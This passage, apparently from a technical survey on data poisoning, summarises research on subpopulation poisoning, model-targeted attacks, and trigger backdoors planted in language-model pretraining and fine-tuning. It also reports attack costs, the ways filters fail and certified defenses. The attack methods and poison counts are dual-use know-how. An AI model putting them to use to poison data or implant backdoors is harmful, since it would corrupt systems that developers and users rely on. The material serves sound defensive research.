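If the difference is small, a model can get the group wrong and still fit everything else about as well as before. If it is large, any model that fails on the group also fails on many other examples, and the attacker has to outweigh all of them. For example, a straight boundary can cut off a cluster at the edge of its class, but it can't cut off one in the middle without cutting off some of its neighbors too. In one dataset, Rose and colleagues found two groups of similar size, about equally far from the boundary, that the clean model classified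 perfectly. One needed only half as many poisoned points as the other.

The loss difference was also the best of the four predictors on UCI Adult, where Rose and colleagues attacked 2,736 groups of low-income people defined by up to three attributes, such as occupation and sex. They looked for a more meaningful predictor among groups that made up 1–2% of the training set and that the clean model classified perfectly. These groups were easier to attack if many people with the same attributes had high incomes, since those people already pull the model toward the label the attacker wants. But a group's description is a poor guide to its vulnerability, because even groups with similar proportions of high earners varied widely in difficulty. Getting the model to misclassify half of the low-income women in clerical jobs took poisoned examples equal to 7% of the 15,682-example training set (about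 1,100) if their relationship status was "not in family", but 2% (about 300) if it was "unmarried".

### The faulty model the attacker aims for

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, designed the attack that Rose and colleagues used. The attacker knows the training data and the learning procedure, and can add examples with any valid features and any label. They first choose a target model $\theta_p$ with the desired fault, such as misclassifying everyone in one group, and then:

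1. Train a model $\theta_t$ on the clean data and the poisoned examples chosen so far.
2. Find the labeled example $(x, y)$ with the largest value of $\ell(\theta_t; x, y) - \ell(\theta_p; x, y)$, where $\ell$ is the loss. The current model fits this example badly and the target model fits it well.
3. Add the example to the poisoned set and return to step 1, until the trained model is close enough to the target.

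Each new example raises the current model's total loss relative to the target model's, so training moves toward the target. The attacker doesn't have to choose the number of examples in advance, which most earlier attacks required.

If the loss is convex and the victim uses suitable regularization (a penalty on large parameters), Suya and colleagues prove that the attack converges. Within $T$ steps it produces a model whose loss on any example exceeds the target model's by at most

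$$\epsilon = \frac{\alpha(T) + L(\theta_p; D_c) - L(\theta_c; D_c)}{\gamma\, T}$$

Here $L$ is the total loss on a dataset, $D_c$ is the clean training data, and $\theta_c$ is the model trained on $D_c$ alone. The constant $\gamma$ depends on the target and the task, and $\alpha(T)$ grows only logarithmically with $T$, so $\epsilon$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The numerator also contains the difference in loss between the target and the clean model, so an attacker should prefer a target that fits the clean data well apart from the desired fault.

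Suya and colleagues also derive a minimum number of poisoned examples. The argument is easiest to follow without regularization. Training ends at the target model only if no other model has a lower total loss. Suppose another model $\theta$ fits the clean data better than the target does. The poisoned examples $D_p$ then have to make up for this advantage, and each can contribute no more than the largest possible difference in loss on a single example. This gives

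$$|D_p| \;\ge\; \frac{L(\theta_p; D_c) - L(\theta; D_c)}{\max_{x,y}\,\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta_p; x, y)\big]}$$

If $\theta$'s total loss on the clean data is 300 lower than the target model's, and the two models' losses on any single example differ by at most 3, the attacker needs at least 100 poisoned examples. The inequality holds for every $\theta$, so the attacker can compute the bound for each model that comes up during the attack and keep the highest.

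This result supports the predictor of Rose and colleagues, because the bound applies to any attack that only adds examples and its numerator grows with the loss difference. Their correlation alone could have been a peculiarity of the attack they used, since they measured the loss difference on the same kind of candidate models that they gave the attack as targets.

Suya and colleagues tested the attack on three clusters of low-income people in UCI Adult, all of whom the clean model classified correctly. The target model misclassified all of them. For comparison, they ran the earlier KKT attack, which tries to reach the same target with copies of only two distinct examples. With a support vector machine as the victim, the results were:

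| Group | Poisoned examples | Lower bound | Accuracy on the group, new attack | Accuracy on the group, KKT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 0 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 0.5% | 15.4% |
| Cluster 1 | 2,097 | 1,831 | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Cluster 2 | 2,163 | 1,863 | 0.3% | 20.3% |

On logistic regression, the new attack also lowered accuracy on each group below 1%, while the KKT attack left it between 24% and 96%.

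The new attack used only 12–16% more examples than the lower bound, so it was close to optimal for reaching these particular models. However, an attacker usually wants a group misclassified and doesn't care which model does it. When Suya and colleagues chose the target models more carefully, they needed only 1,179 to 1,268 examples to bring accuracy to 0% on three clusters selected in the same way. That is well below the bounds in the table, which apply only to the models in that experiment. Rose and colleagues show a more extreme case, in which misclassifying half of one synthetic group took 87 poisoned points with a good target model and 647 with a bad one. The minimum number of examples needed to achieve a goal, rather than to reach a particular model, is still unknown, because finding it would mean considering every model that achieves the goal.

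With the same 1,179 to 1,268 examples, random label flipping lowered accuracy on the three groups from 100% to between 3% and 31%, so the simple attack is only slightly weaker. Suya and colleagues suggest this is because the members of a group lie close together, so mislabeled members already affect the right region, and because most features in UCI Adult are yes-or-no values, which leave little to optimize. Choosing the examples well mattered more in an availability attack on images of the digits 1 and 7, where raising the overall error to 5% took 6,510 poisoned images with label flipping and 1,737 with the model-targeted attack.

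The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. The unmodified attack lowered a three-layer network's accuracy on the 1s by less than 2% when the task was telling 1s from 7s, even with about half as many poisoned images as clean ones. A modified version worked on this kind of network but gave erratic results on convolutional networks. Even label flipping with a fixed number of images led to very different error rates when only the random starting parameters changed. For a neural network, it therefore makes more sense to measure how often a given number of poisoned examples succeeds than to look for a number that is always enough.

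### The size of the victim's model

Jagielski and colleagues found that label flipping did more damage to larger models, but they attacked different clusters in each model. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the same annotated groups in models of different sizes. They ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on three datasets: UCI Adult, with logistic regression and small neural networks; CivilComments, with four BERT models that detect toxic comments; and CelebA, with three ResNets that predict celebrities' gender from photos.

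Their attacker changes the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones, so a rate of 2 means two thirds of the group's labels are false. This keeps the training set at its original size but requires write access to it, which many attackers don't have.

At a poisoning rate of 1, average target damage was 82% higher in the largest model than in the smallest on UCI Adult and 27% higher on CivilComments, but no higher on CelebA. At a rate of 2, it was 89%, 45% and 22% higher, respectively. These are relative increases, not percentage points. They support the 2021 finding as a tendency, but it did not hold for every group, since at a rate of 2 the largest BERT model was less accurate than the smallest on only 21 of 32 groups. The CelebA averages cover only eight groups.

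Model size mattered most for groups of medium size. For a group of 314 nontoxic CivilComments comments annotated "buddhist", a rate of 2 lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points in the smallest model, BERT Tiny, and by 82 points in BERT Medium. Damage to the smallest groups was small in every model, averaging 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA. For the largest groups, the models differed by only 1 or 2 points at this rate.

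Gupta and colleagues attribute this to large models' ability to memorize the labels of a rare group, including false ones. In their example with clusters of points in a plane, poisoning one cluster barely moved the boundary of logistic regression, but the boundary of a two-layer network with 300 nodes bent to fit the false labels.

They also found that larger groups were easier to poison. This seems to contradict Rose and colleagues, who saw no clear relation between size and difficulty, but the two studies count poisoned examples differently. At a fixed rate relative to group size, the attacker falsifies about 209 labels in a group of 314 and about 3,700 in a group of 5,541. Averaged over the models, damage was 48 points in the smaller group and 79 in the larger, but the attacker used nearly 18 times as many false labels in the larger.

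The damage also varied by dataset. For a group that makes up 3% of the training set, the largest model lost up to 80 points of accuracy on UCI Adult, about 35 on CivilComments and 25 on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues suspect the difference depends on how directly the inputs show who belongs to the group. UCI Adult includes sex and education as input features, but in CelebA a model has to infer hair color or age from a photo's pixels.

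### The size of the training set

Large language models start with pretraining, a stage in which they learn to predict text, mostly from the web. Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Because larger models usually train on more text, poisoning would then become less practical as models grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption with the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time.

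They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase appears in its input, and write normally otherwise.

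Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high for improbable text, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled output. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If the attack had needed the same share of tokens for both models, the largest would have required about 5,400 documents. Poisoning 0.1% of its tokens would have required about 155,000.

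The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other settings. Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of the open 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia to make it switch from English to German after a trigger, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same. The switch worked more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set contained 1,000 examples (5–9% poisoned), 10,000 or 100,000 (0.05–0.09% poisoned). Training settings had a larger effect than dataset size. With 1,000 examples in the set, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the required number of poisoned examples from 20 to 90.

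Souly and colleagues note that a larger model trains on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but also needs fewer examples to learn. Learning from fewer examples can't be the whole explanation, because doubling the clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference. Another reason is probably that clean text never contains the trigger, so the model learns about it only from the 250 poisoned documents. In a subpopulation attack, mislabeled examples compete with correctly labeled members of the same group, and a larger dataset usually contains more of these. We therefore shouldn't expect the constant count to hold for attacks on natural groups.

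The count also covers only implanting a backdoor, which may not last into a finished product. Companies train a pretrained model further to make it a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives a realistic version of this stage. In a simplified version, they trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, and 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also did not test models with more than 13 billion parameters. Nor did they test more complicated behavior, such as an agent taking harmful actions in certain situations, which may require more poisoned examples.

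The conclusion that attacks become easier as models grow rests partly on experiments showing that the number of poisoned examples needed stays about the same. It also depends on access to the training data, since a larger dataset draws on more sources that an attacker might control.

### How much of a dataset an outsider can reach

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider with $60 could have gained control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images from the web. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. An outsider with $1,000 could have controlled between 0.01% and 0.61% of each of the ten datasets they studied, and the share tended to be larger in older datasets.

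To estimate the effect without poisoning public data, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. They left the captions unchanged, because an outsider couldn't have altered them. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's intended wrong label in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. All 1,000 images had suitable captions and came from sources that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000 in total, so these results don't show what an attacker could achieve with $60.

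Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, which is far more text than 250 documents. Such an attack may never have happened. Carlini and colleagues looked for earlier tampering in two image datasets and found no evidence of it.

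The researchers informed the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted integrity checks, which let users verify that a downloaded file is the one the maintainers collected. The researchers also added support for these checks to the most popular download tool and notified Wikipedia. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper lacked the checks. The checks can also reject harmless changes, such as a resized image, and they can't detect poison that was already in a file when the maintainers collected it.

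### Numbers side by side

The table lists these attacks alongside two earlier ones. Its two columns of shares and rates use different reference sets, so figures in one can't be compared with figures in the other.

| Attack | Goal | Poisoned examples | Share of the whole training set | Rate relative to the attacked group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping by Jagielski and colleagues, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Errors on one group | About 180 | 0.7% | 1 | Error up 62 points on the five worst-hit groups |
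| Gradient matching in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, CIFAR-10 from scratch | One photo misclassified | 500 | 1% | Does not apply | 26% success |
| Model-targeted attack by Suya and colleagues, UCI Adult | Errors on one group | 1,179–1,268 | 7.5–8.1% | Not reported | Accuracy from 100% to 0% |
| Model-targeted attack by Rose and colleagues, two groups of female clerical workers | Half of the group misclassified | About 300 and 1,100 | 2% and 7% | Not reported | Goal reached |
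| Label flipping by Gupta and colleagues, BERT Tiny and BERT Medium | Errors on a group of 314 comments | About 209 | Not reported | 2 | Accuracy down 2 and 82 points |
| Pretraining backdoor by Souly and colleagues, 600 million and 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 0.0035% and 0.00016% of tokens | Does not apply | Worked at both sizes |
| Fine-tuning backdoor by Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German after a trigger | 50–90 | 5–9% of 1,000 examples, 0.05–0.09% of 100,000 | Does not apply | Over 80% success |
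| Image replacement by Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M | One image misclassified | 1,000 | 0.00025% | Does not apply | 60% success |

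## Can poisoned training examples be found and removed?

Integrity checks protect a file only after the maintainers have collected it, so a developer who distrusts the data has to search the training set. The usual method is to train a model on all the data, score how unusual each example looks, remove the most unusual ones and train again. Such filters stop many attacks that weren't designed to evade them. They help against subpopulation attacks on some groups but fail for others, and Jagielski and colleagues prove that for one type of learner no algorithm can prevent the damage. Certified defenses instead guarantee a limit on how much a given amount of poison can change a model's errors or predictions, but the strongest guarantees require a large loss of accuracy.

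### How four filters choose what to remove

TRIM removes examples with a high loss, because a model that has learned mostly from correct labels fits false ones badly. If the developer believes that $m$ of the $n$ training examples are poisoned, they:

1. Train a model on the examples they are currently keeping, which at first means all of them.
2. Calculate the loss of all $n$ examples, including any they removed earlier.
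3. Keep the $n - m$ examples with the lowest loss, and return to step 1 until the selection stops changing.

The ILTM defense is equivalent to TRIM for general models. SEVER scores examples by their gradients instead of their losses. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the examples whose gradients lie furthest along it, since these have the most influence on the parameters.

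Activation clustering and spectral signatures are defenses against backdoors that examine the features a trained network computes for its training examples. A stop sign that the network labels "speed limit" because of a sticker, for example, should have different features from a real speed-limit sign. Activation clustering divides the examples with the same label into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the main direction of variation among the features and removes the examples furthest along it.

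### How a loss filter can discard the genuine examples

Jagielski and colleagues show how TRIM can fail, using three groups of 20 points each, classified by logistic regression. The attacker adds 30 mislabeled points to the second group. This shifts the boundary until the model mostly predicts the false label for that group, so the genuine points there have higher loss than the mislabeled ones. TRIM then removes the genuine points, and the next model is even more wrong about the group. SEVER gave similar results on this data.

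If a model treats all members of a group alike, a filter that removes the points with the highest loss starts with whichever label is rarer in the group. With 30 false labels and 20 true ones, the model gives the false label a probability of 0.6. The loss is then 0.51 for a poisoned point and 0.92 for a genuine one, so a filter that removes 30 points removes all 20 genuine ones first. If the attacker had added only 10 points, the poisoned ones would have a loss of 1.10 and the genuine ones 0.41, and the filter would work.

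This rule holds only loosely for real networks. Jagielski and colleagues tested both filters on the UTKFace gender classifier with only its last layer retrained. They gave the filters the exact number of poisoned photos to remove and allowed up to five rounds. The table shows the target damage in percentage points without a filter, with TRIM and with SEVER, in that order, for the groups with the most damage at each poisoning rate.

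| Poisoning rate | Worst-hit group | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 / 1 / −2 | 12 / 12 / 13 | 12 / 3 / 8 | 12 / −7 / −1 |
| 1 | 26 / 16 / 21 | 18 / 18 / 10 | 18 / 15 / 2 | 14 / 6 / 4 |
| 2 | 48 / −2 / 17 | 31 / 6 / 17 | 29 / 19 / 18 | 24 / 26 / 18 |

The filters TRIM and SEVER reduced the damage on average, though Jagielski and colleagues rightly call both inconsistent. Across the four groups at a rate of 2, mean damage fell from 33 points to about 12 with TRIM and 18 with SEVER. At that rate, TRIM cut the damage to one group from 48 points to −2, but the damage to another rose from 24 to 26.

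These averages probably overstate how well the filters work. A real developer doesn't know how many examples are poisoned. The experiment also used the groups on which the undefended model did worst. Chance had contributed to that damage, so some of these groups would have recovered after any retraining. On film reviews, TRIM reduced the damage by about 8% when all layers of BERT were retrained, and not at all when only the last layers were.

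The backdoor filters did no better. Jagielski and colleagues tried them on the worst-hit group of two models, with a poisoning rate of 1 for UTKFace and 2 for IMDB:

| Model | Filter | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, last layer | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 | 3.8 |
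| UTKFace, last layer | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
| IMDB, all layers | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 | 1.3 |
| IMDB, all layers | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 | 0.6 |

On UTKFace, activation clustering removed all of the roughly 40 poisoned photos, but it removed about 1,800 photos in total. The damage to the target subpopulation hardly changed, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to the loss of a quarter of the training data. On IMDB, spectral signatures removed 15% of the reviews but only 13.3% of the poisoned ones, so removing reviews at random would have worked about as well.

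### When no algorithm can help

Jagielski and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. It assumes that:

- The data come from $k$ groups that don't overlap, and the learner knows which group each input belongs to.
- There are two possible labels.
- The learner gives a whole group one label, based only on the labels of that group's training examples, and chooses the label that produces the fewest errors on them.

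For any training set of $n$ examples, some attack with at most $n/k$ poisoned examples then makes every such learner return its original model with probability below one half. If the smallest group makes up a share $w$ of the data distribution, fewer than $2wn$ poisoned examples are enough with probability at least $1 - \exp(-wn/2)$.

In the proof, the attacker takes the group with the fewest training examples and adds a copy of each one with the opposite label. The smallest of $k$ groups has at most $n/k$ members, so the attacker adds at most $n/k$ copies. The training set would be the same if the copies were genuine and the originals were poison, so nobody can determine from this data which labels are true. The copies only produce a tie between the two labels, and the attacker needs one more example to be certain of the result.

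With $n = 50{,}000$ training examples and 100 groups, at most 500 poisoned examples are enough. If the smallest group has a weight $w$ of 0.2%, it should have about 100 training examples, and 200 poisoned examples are enough with a probability of at least $1 - \exp(-50)$. The exponent appears to be a mistake, since the standard form of the Chernoff bound used in the proof gives $1 - \exp(-wn/3)$, or $1 - \exp(-33)$ here. With either exponent, 200 poisoned examples are almost certain to be enough.

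The theorem applies to nearest-neighbor classifiers, mixture models and linear models with more parameters than they need. Jagielski and colleagues cite work by Vitaly Feldman that suggests neural networks behave similarly, but they acknowledge that a particular network may not classify each group separately. Their experiments support this caveat, since some groups resisted the attack. When a network uses information from outside the group, a filter has some basis for detecting the poisoned examples.

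The theorem also covers only defenses that use no human input. A person looking at the photos can see which ones show stop signs. Jagielski and colleagues suggest using a diverse, carefully annotated validation set to detect attacks, but building one takes a lot of work, and the developer has to know which groups might be attacked.

### Finding out which group is under attack

A developer who doesn't know which group to check could cluster trusted validation data, as an attacker does with ClusterMatch, and measure accuracy in each cluster. This works better with more validation examples per cluster. With 70 photos in a cluster and a true accuracy of 86%, the measured accuracy typically varies by about 4 percentage points. The worst of 100 equally accurate clusters would then appear about 10 points too low by chance, but a 60-point drop, as in the strongest CIFAR-10 attacks, would be obvious.

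With only nine photos per cluster, the worst of 100 clusters would score about 30 points too low by chance, so the developer would probably miss a drop of 22 points. These are rough estimates. Real clusters also differ in difficulty, so the developer would need results from a trusted earlier model for comparison. The validation labels must also come from a trustworthy source, because if the same contributors supplied the training labels, both sets may contain the same false labels.

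### Bounds on what an attacker can do to a filtered dataset

Testing a filter against known attacks doesn't show what a better attack would do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore derived an upper bound on the damage from any attack that only adds examples. Their defender removes examples that are too far from the center of their class and trains a linear classifier on the rest. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of examples that would pass the filter, $D_c$ the $n$ clean examples, and $\epsilon$ the number of poisoned examples divided by $n$. For any model $\theta$, the worst average loss the attacker can cause is approximately at most

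$$\frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so that model's loss can't be higher than the loss of $\theta$. Each poisoned example that passes the filter adds at most the maximum loss of $\theta$ on such examples. If $\theta$ has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any example that passes, the bound for $\epsilon = 0.3$ is $0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.11$. The developer searches for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest bound.

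The bound assumes that the loss is convex, that training and test loss are similar, and that the filter removes little important clean data. Computing it also requires a clean dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defenses at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

They first studied an ideal filter that knows the true class centers. Even with $\epsilon = 0.3$, it kept the error below a certified 7% on the digits 1 and 7, and 10% on the dog and fish photos that Koh and Liang used. On IMDB, however, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.03$ got past the same filter and raised the error from 12% to 23%. Each review was represented by 89,527 word counts, most of them irrelevant, which gave the attacker many ways to craft examples that the filter would accept.

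A real developer has to estimate the class centers from data that may be poisoned. With $\epsilon$ up to 0.05, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the two image datasets. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the poisoned examples shifted the estimated centers so far that the filter let harmful examples through. The error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish.

These bounds offer little protection to small groups because they limit only the average error over all inputs. A model with a total error of 7% could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the data.

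*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), a later paper by the same researchers, tested attacks against five filters. One filter measures a point's distance from the center of its class, and another measures that distance only along the line between the two class centers. The other three use the point's loss, its distance from its nearest neighbors, and its distance from the subspace that contains most of the data. The existing attacks tested all failed against these filters. Three new attacks, designed to take filters into account, got past a broad range of them. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on a set of spam emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

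The filters fail because they test whether each example is unusual on its own, while an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples so that each one looks normal. Koh and colleagues also found that poisoned examples need not have a high loss once the model has trained on them. Stronger regularization can help the attacker, because it makes the model less able to fit the poisoned examples separately from the rest. The attacker in their experiments knew the clean training data, the test set and the filter, which few real attackers would. The filters were fully automatic, so a person might have noticed something odd in the poisoned emails.

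### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned examples without trying to identify them. It divides the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate network on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed function of the example itself, such as the sum of its pixel values, determines which part it goes into, so adding or deleting an example changes only one part and at most one vote.

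Suppose 250 networks classify a photo, and 150 vote for "stop sign", 59 for "speed limit" and the rest for other classes. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two. After 45 poisoned examples the vote is still 105 to 104, so 45 added examples cannot change the answer. In general, the number of additions and deletions that a prediction is certain to withstand is

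$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\,(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c])}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is there because ties go to the class with the lower number. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an addition, so the photo above is safe against 22 altered examples.

This guarantee holds for neural networks and for any kind of poisoned example, with no assumption about the data distribution. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on networks trained on clean data. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so the answer may still be wrong.

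If the attacker can change labels but not images, the networks can share features learned from all the images without using their labels. Each network then needs only a few labeled examples. The table compares the two versions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 43-class benchmark of German traffic signs. Each certificate is the number of changes that at least half the test images are certain to withstand.

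| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy, any poison | Additions or deletions withstood | Accuracy, labels only | Label changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 97.1% | 25 |
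| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 96.8% | 50 |

On CIFAR-10, the general version achieves 70% accuracy at best, compared with about 95% for the single ResNet-18 that Lu and colleagues trained on the whole dataset. Using more networks allows larger vote margins but leaves each network less data to learn from. The version for label changes loses much less accuracy. Its guarantee covers an attacker who changes existing labels, as in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, but not the attack by Jagielski and colleagues, which adds new mislabeled images.

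### What vote margins mean for small groups

A certificate that covers half of all test images may not cover any from a group that makes up 1% of them. Members of small groups also tend to be hard to certify because they have few training examples. If a group has 150 training examples and the developer trains 250 networks, about 55% of the networks are trained on none of them. Those networks' predictions for the group depend on similar images, so their votes may be divided even without an attack.

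Using fewer networks helps each one learn about the group, but $k$ networks cannot certify a prediction against more than $k/2$ poisoned examples. At a poisoning rate of 1, the attacks by Jagielski and colleagues on the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 groups used about 180 poisoned examples on average. To certify even a unanimous vote against that many, the developer would need at least 360 networks, and accuracy had already fallen to 56% with 250. Groups of this size therefore have no guarantee, at least with the networks and training method that Levine and Feizi used.

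An attack can still fail even if no certificate rules it out. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that these certificates can be far too pessimistic for availability attacks that only add examples. They count a network as lost if its part of the data contains even one poisoned example, though that may not be enough to change its vote. They also let the attacker choose a new set of poisoned examples for each test image, whereas a real attacker must use one set for all of them. An attack on a group has the same constraint, because a single set of poisoned examples must work on many members. A developer can compute the certificates separately for each group they know of to see which groups have the smallest margins.

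### Certificates since 2022

Later work has mostly tried to get larger certificates from the same idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each part of the data contribute to several networks. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the robustness of any learner. If the conjecture is correct, both methods come within a constant factor of that limit, provided the networks learn from as few examples as possible. This fits the table above, where shared features improved results far more than additional networks did.

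*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates the exact number of label changes that a prediction can withstand, rather than a lower bound. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends partition and vote to language models and certifies how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to make the model produce a particular harmful word or phrase. It reports certifying more than 90% of cases against nine poisoned examples.

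Another approach is to limit each example's influence during training. Differentially private training does this by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives stronger certificates from this kind of training than an earlier analysis did. The experiments still use CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

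### Filters that remove minorities along with the poison

During training, a newer filter called EPIc repeatedly removes examples whose gradients are far from all others. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Like Oil and Water* against several attacks, including a subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training photos of land birds and water birds. The smallest group is water birds on land. With 2% of the training set poisoned, EPIc reduced the attack's effect to 0.2%, indistinguishable from zero, and overall accuracy was 94.2%.

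EPIc also removed most of the genuine photos of the smallest group, at about the same rate as the poisoned ones. Accuracy on the worst-classified group was 55.3%, compared with 59.1% when the researchers prevented EPIc from removing minority photos, a difference within the variation between their three runs. The difference was larger in a backdoor experiment on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 40.5% instead of 54.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed in that experiment, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss the drop.

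The Waterbirds test doesn't show that EPIc stops the attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, because the attack had little effect even without EPIc. Without the defense, and with the poisoned photos given no more weight than ordinary ones, the attack lowered accuracy on the targeted group by only 0.8%. That group was one of the largest, so the roughly 100 poisoned photos were only a small fraction of it.

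That comparison was part of an experiment on methods meant to improve accuracy for minorities. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a network, finds the examples it misclassifies, and gives them more weight in a second round. It selected 95% of the photos in the smallest group but also 98% of the poisoned ones, which raised the effect of the subpopulation attack from 0.8% to 31.4%. A developer who uses this method because a model does badly on some group could therefore make the attack much stronger.

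Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, mislabeled examples from the group that the model fits best are likely to have a higher loss than genuine examples from any group. A loss threshold low enough to select a minority group will then also select this poison. A filter that removes the examples with the highest losses would reach the poison first, but the defender would have to know when to stop. The proof also assumes that the poison is too rare to change the model's predictions for the group, which is no longer true in a successful attack with a poisoning rate of 2.

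Filters for language-model data have also failed. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report an attack that survived 11 defenses applied to the data, and recommend inspecting the trained model too. For classifiers, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues consider filters that compare the training data with a small set of trusted examples. These sets usually have 10 to 1,000 examples and follow the same distribution as the training data, so they contain few members of minority groups. A set with equal numbers from each group might solve this, but it would require collecting enough minority examples and making sure none are poisoned.

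## How can changed rewards or transitions teach an agent a chosen policy?

A reinforcement-learning agent learns its policy from rewards and the probabilities of moving between states, rather than from a fixed set of labeled examples that a developer could filter. An attacker who can change either the rewards or the probabilities may be able to make their chosen policy optimal. Researchers first studied such changes as a way to encourage useful behavior.

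### Policy teaching as an incentive problem

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, consider someone who benefits from an agent's actions but can't dictate them and can only add rewards. For example, a teacher can offer gold stars for careful homework, parents can offer television time to a child who comes home after school, and a firm can offer discounts to customers who buy. The agent then follows the policy that maximizes its own rewards plus the added ones. In the formal model, the added rewards are attached to states, can't be negative, and must stay within a budget.

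The problem's difficulty depends on what the interested party wants. If they want the policy that is most valuable to them, they must determine which of many desirable policies they can induce within the budget. Zhang and Parkes prove that this is NP-hard by reducing the knapsack problem to it. In their construction, an agent walks past a row of items and takes or leaves each one. Taking an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the interested party the item's value, so the incentives must make up for the total weight of the items taken. Finding the best policy within the budget then means finding the most valuable set of items that fits in a knapsack of limited capacity.

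The problem is much easier if the interested party has already chosen a policy. When the agent's own rewards are known, *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) solves it with a linear program, which computers can handle quickly.

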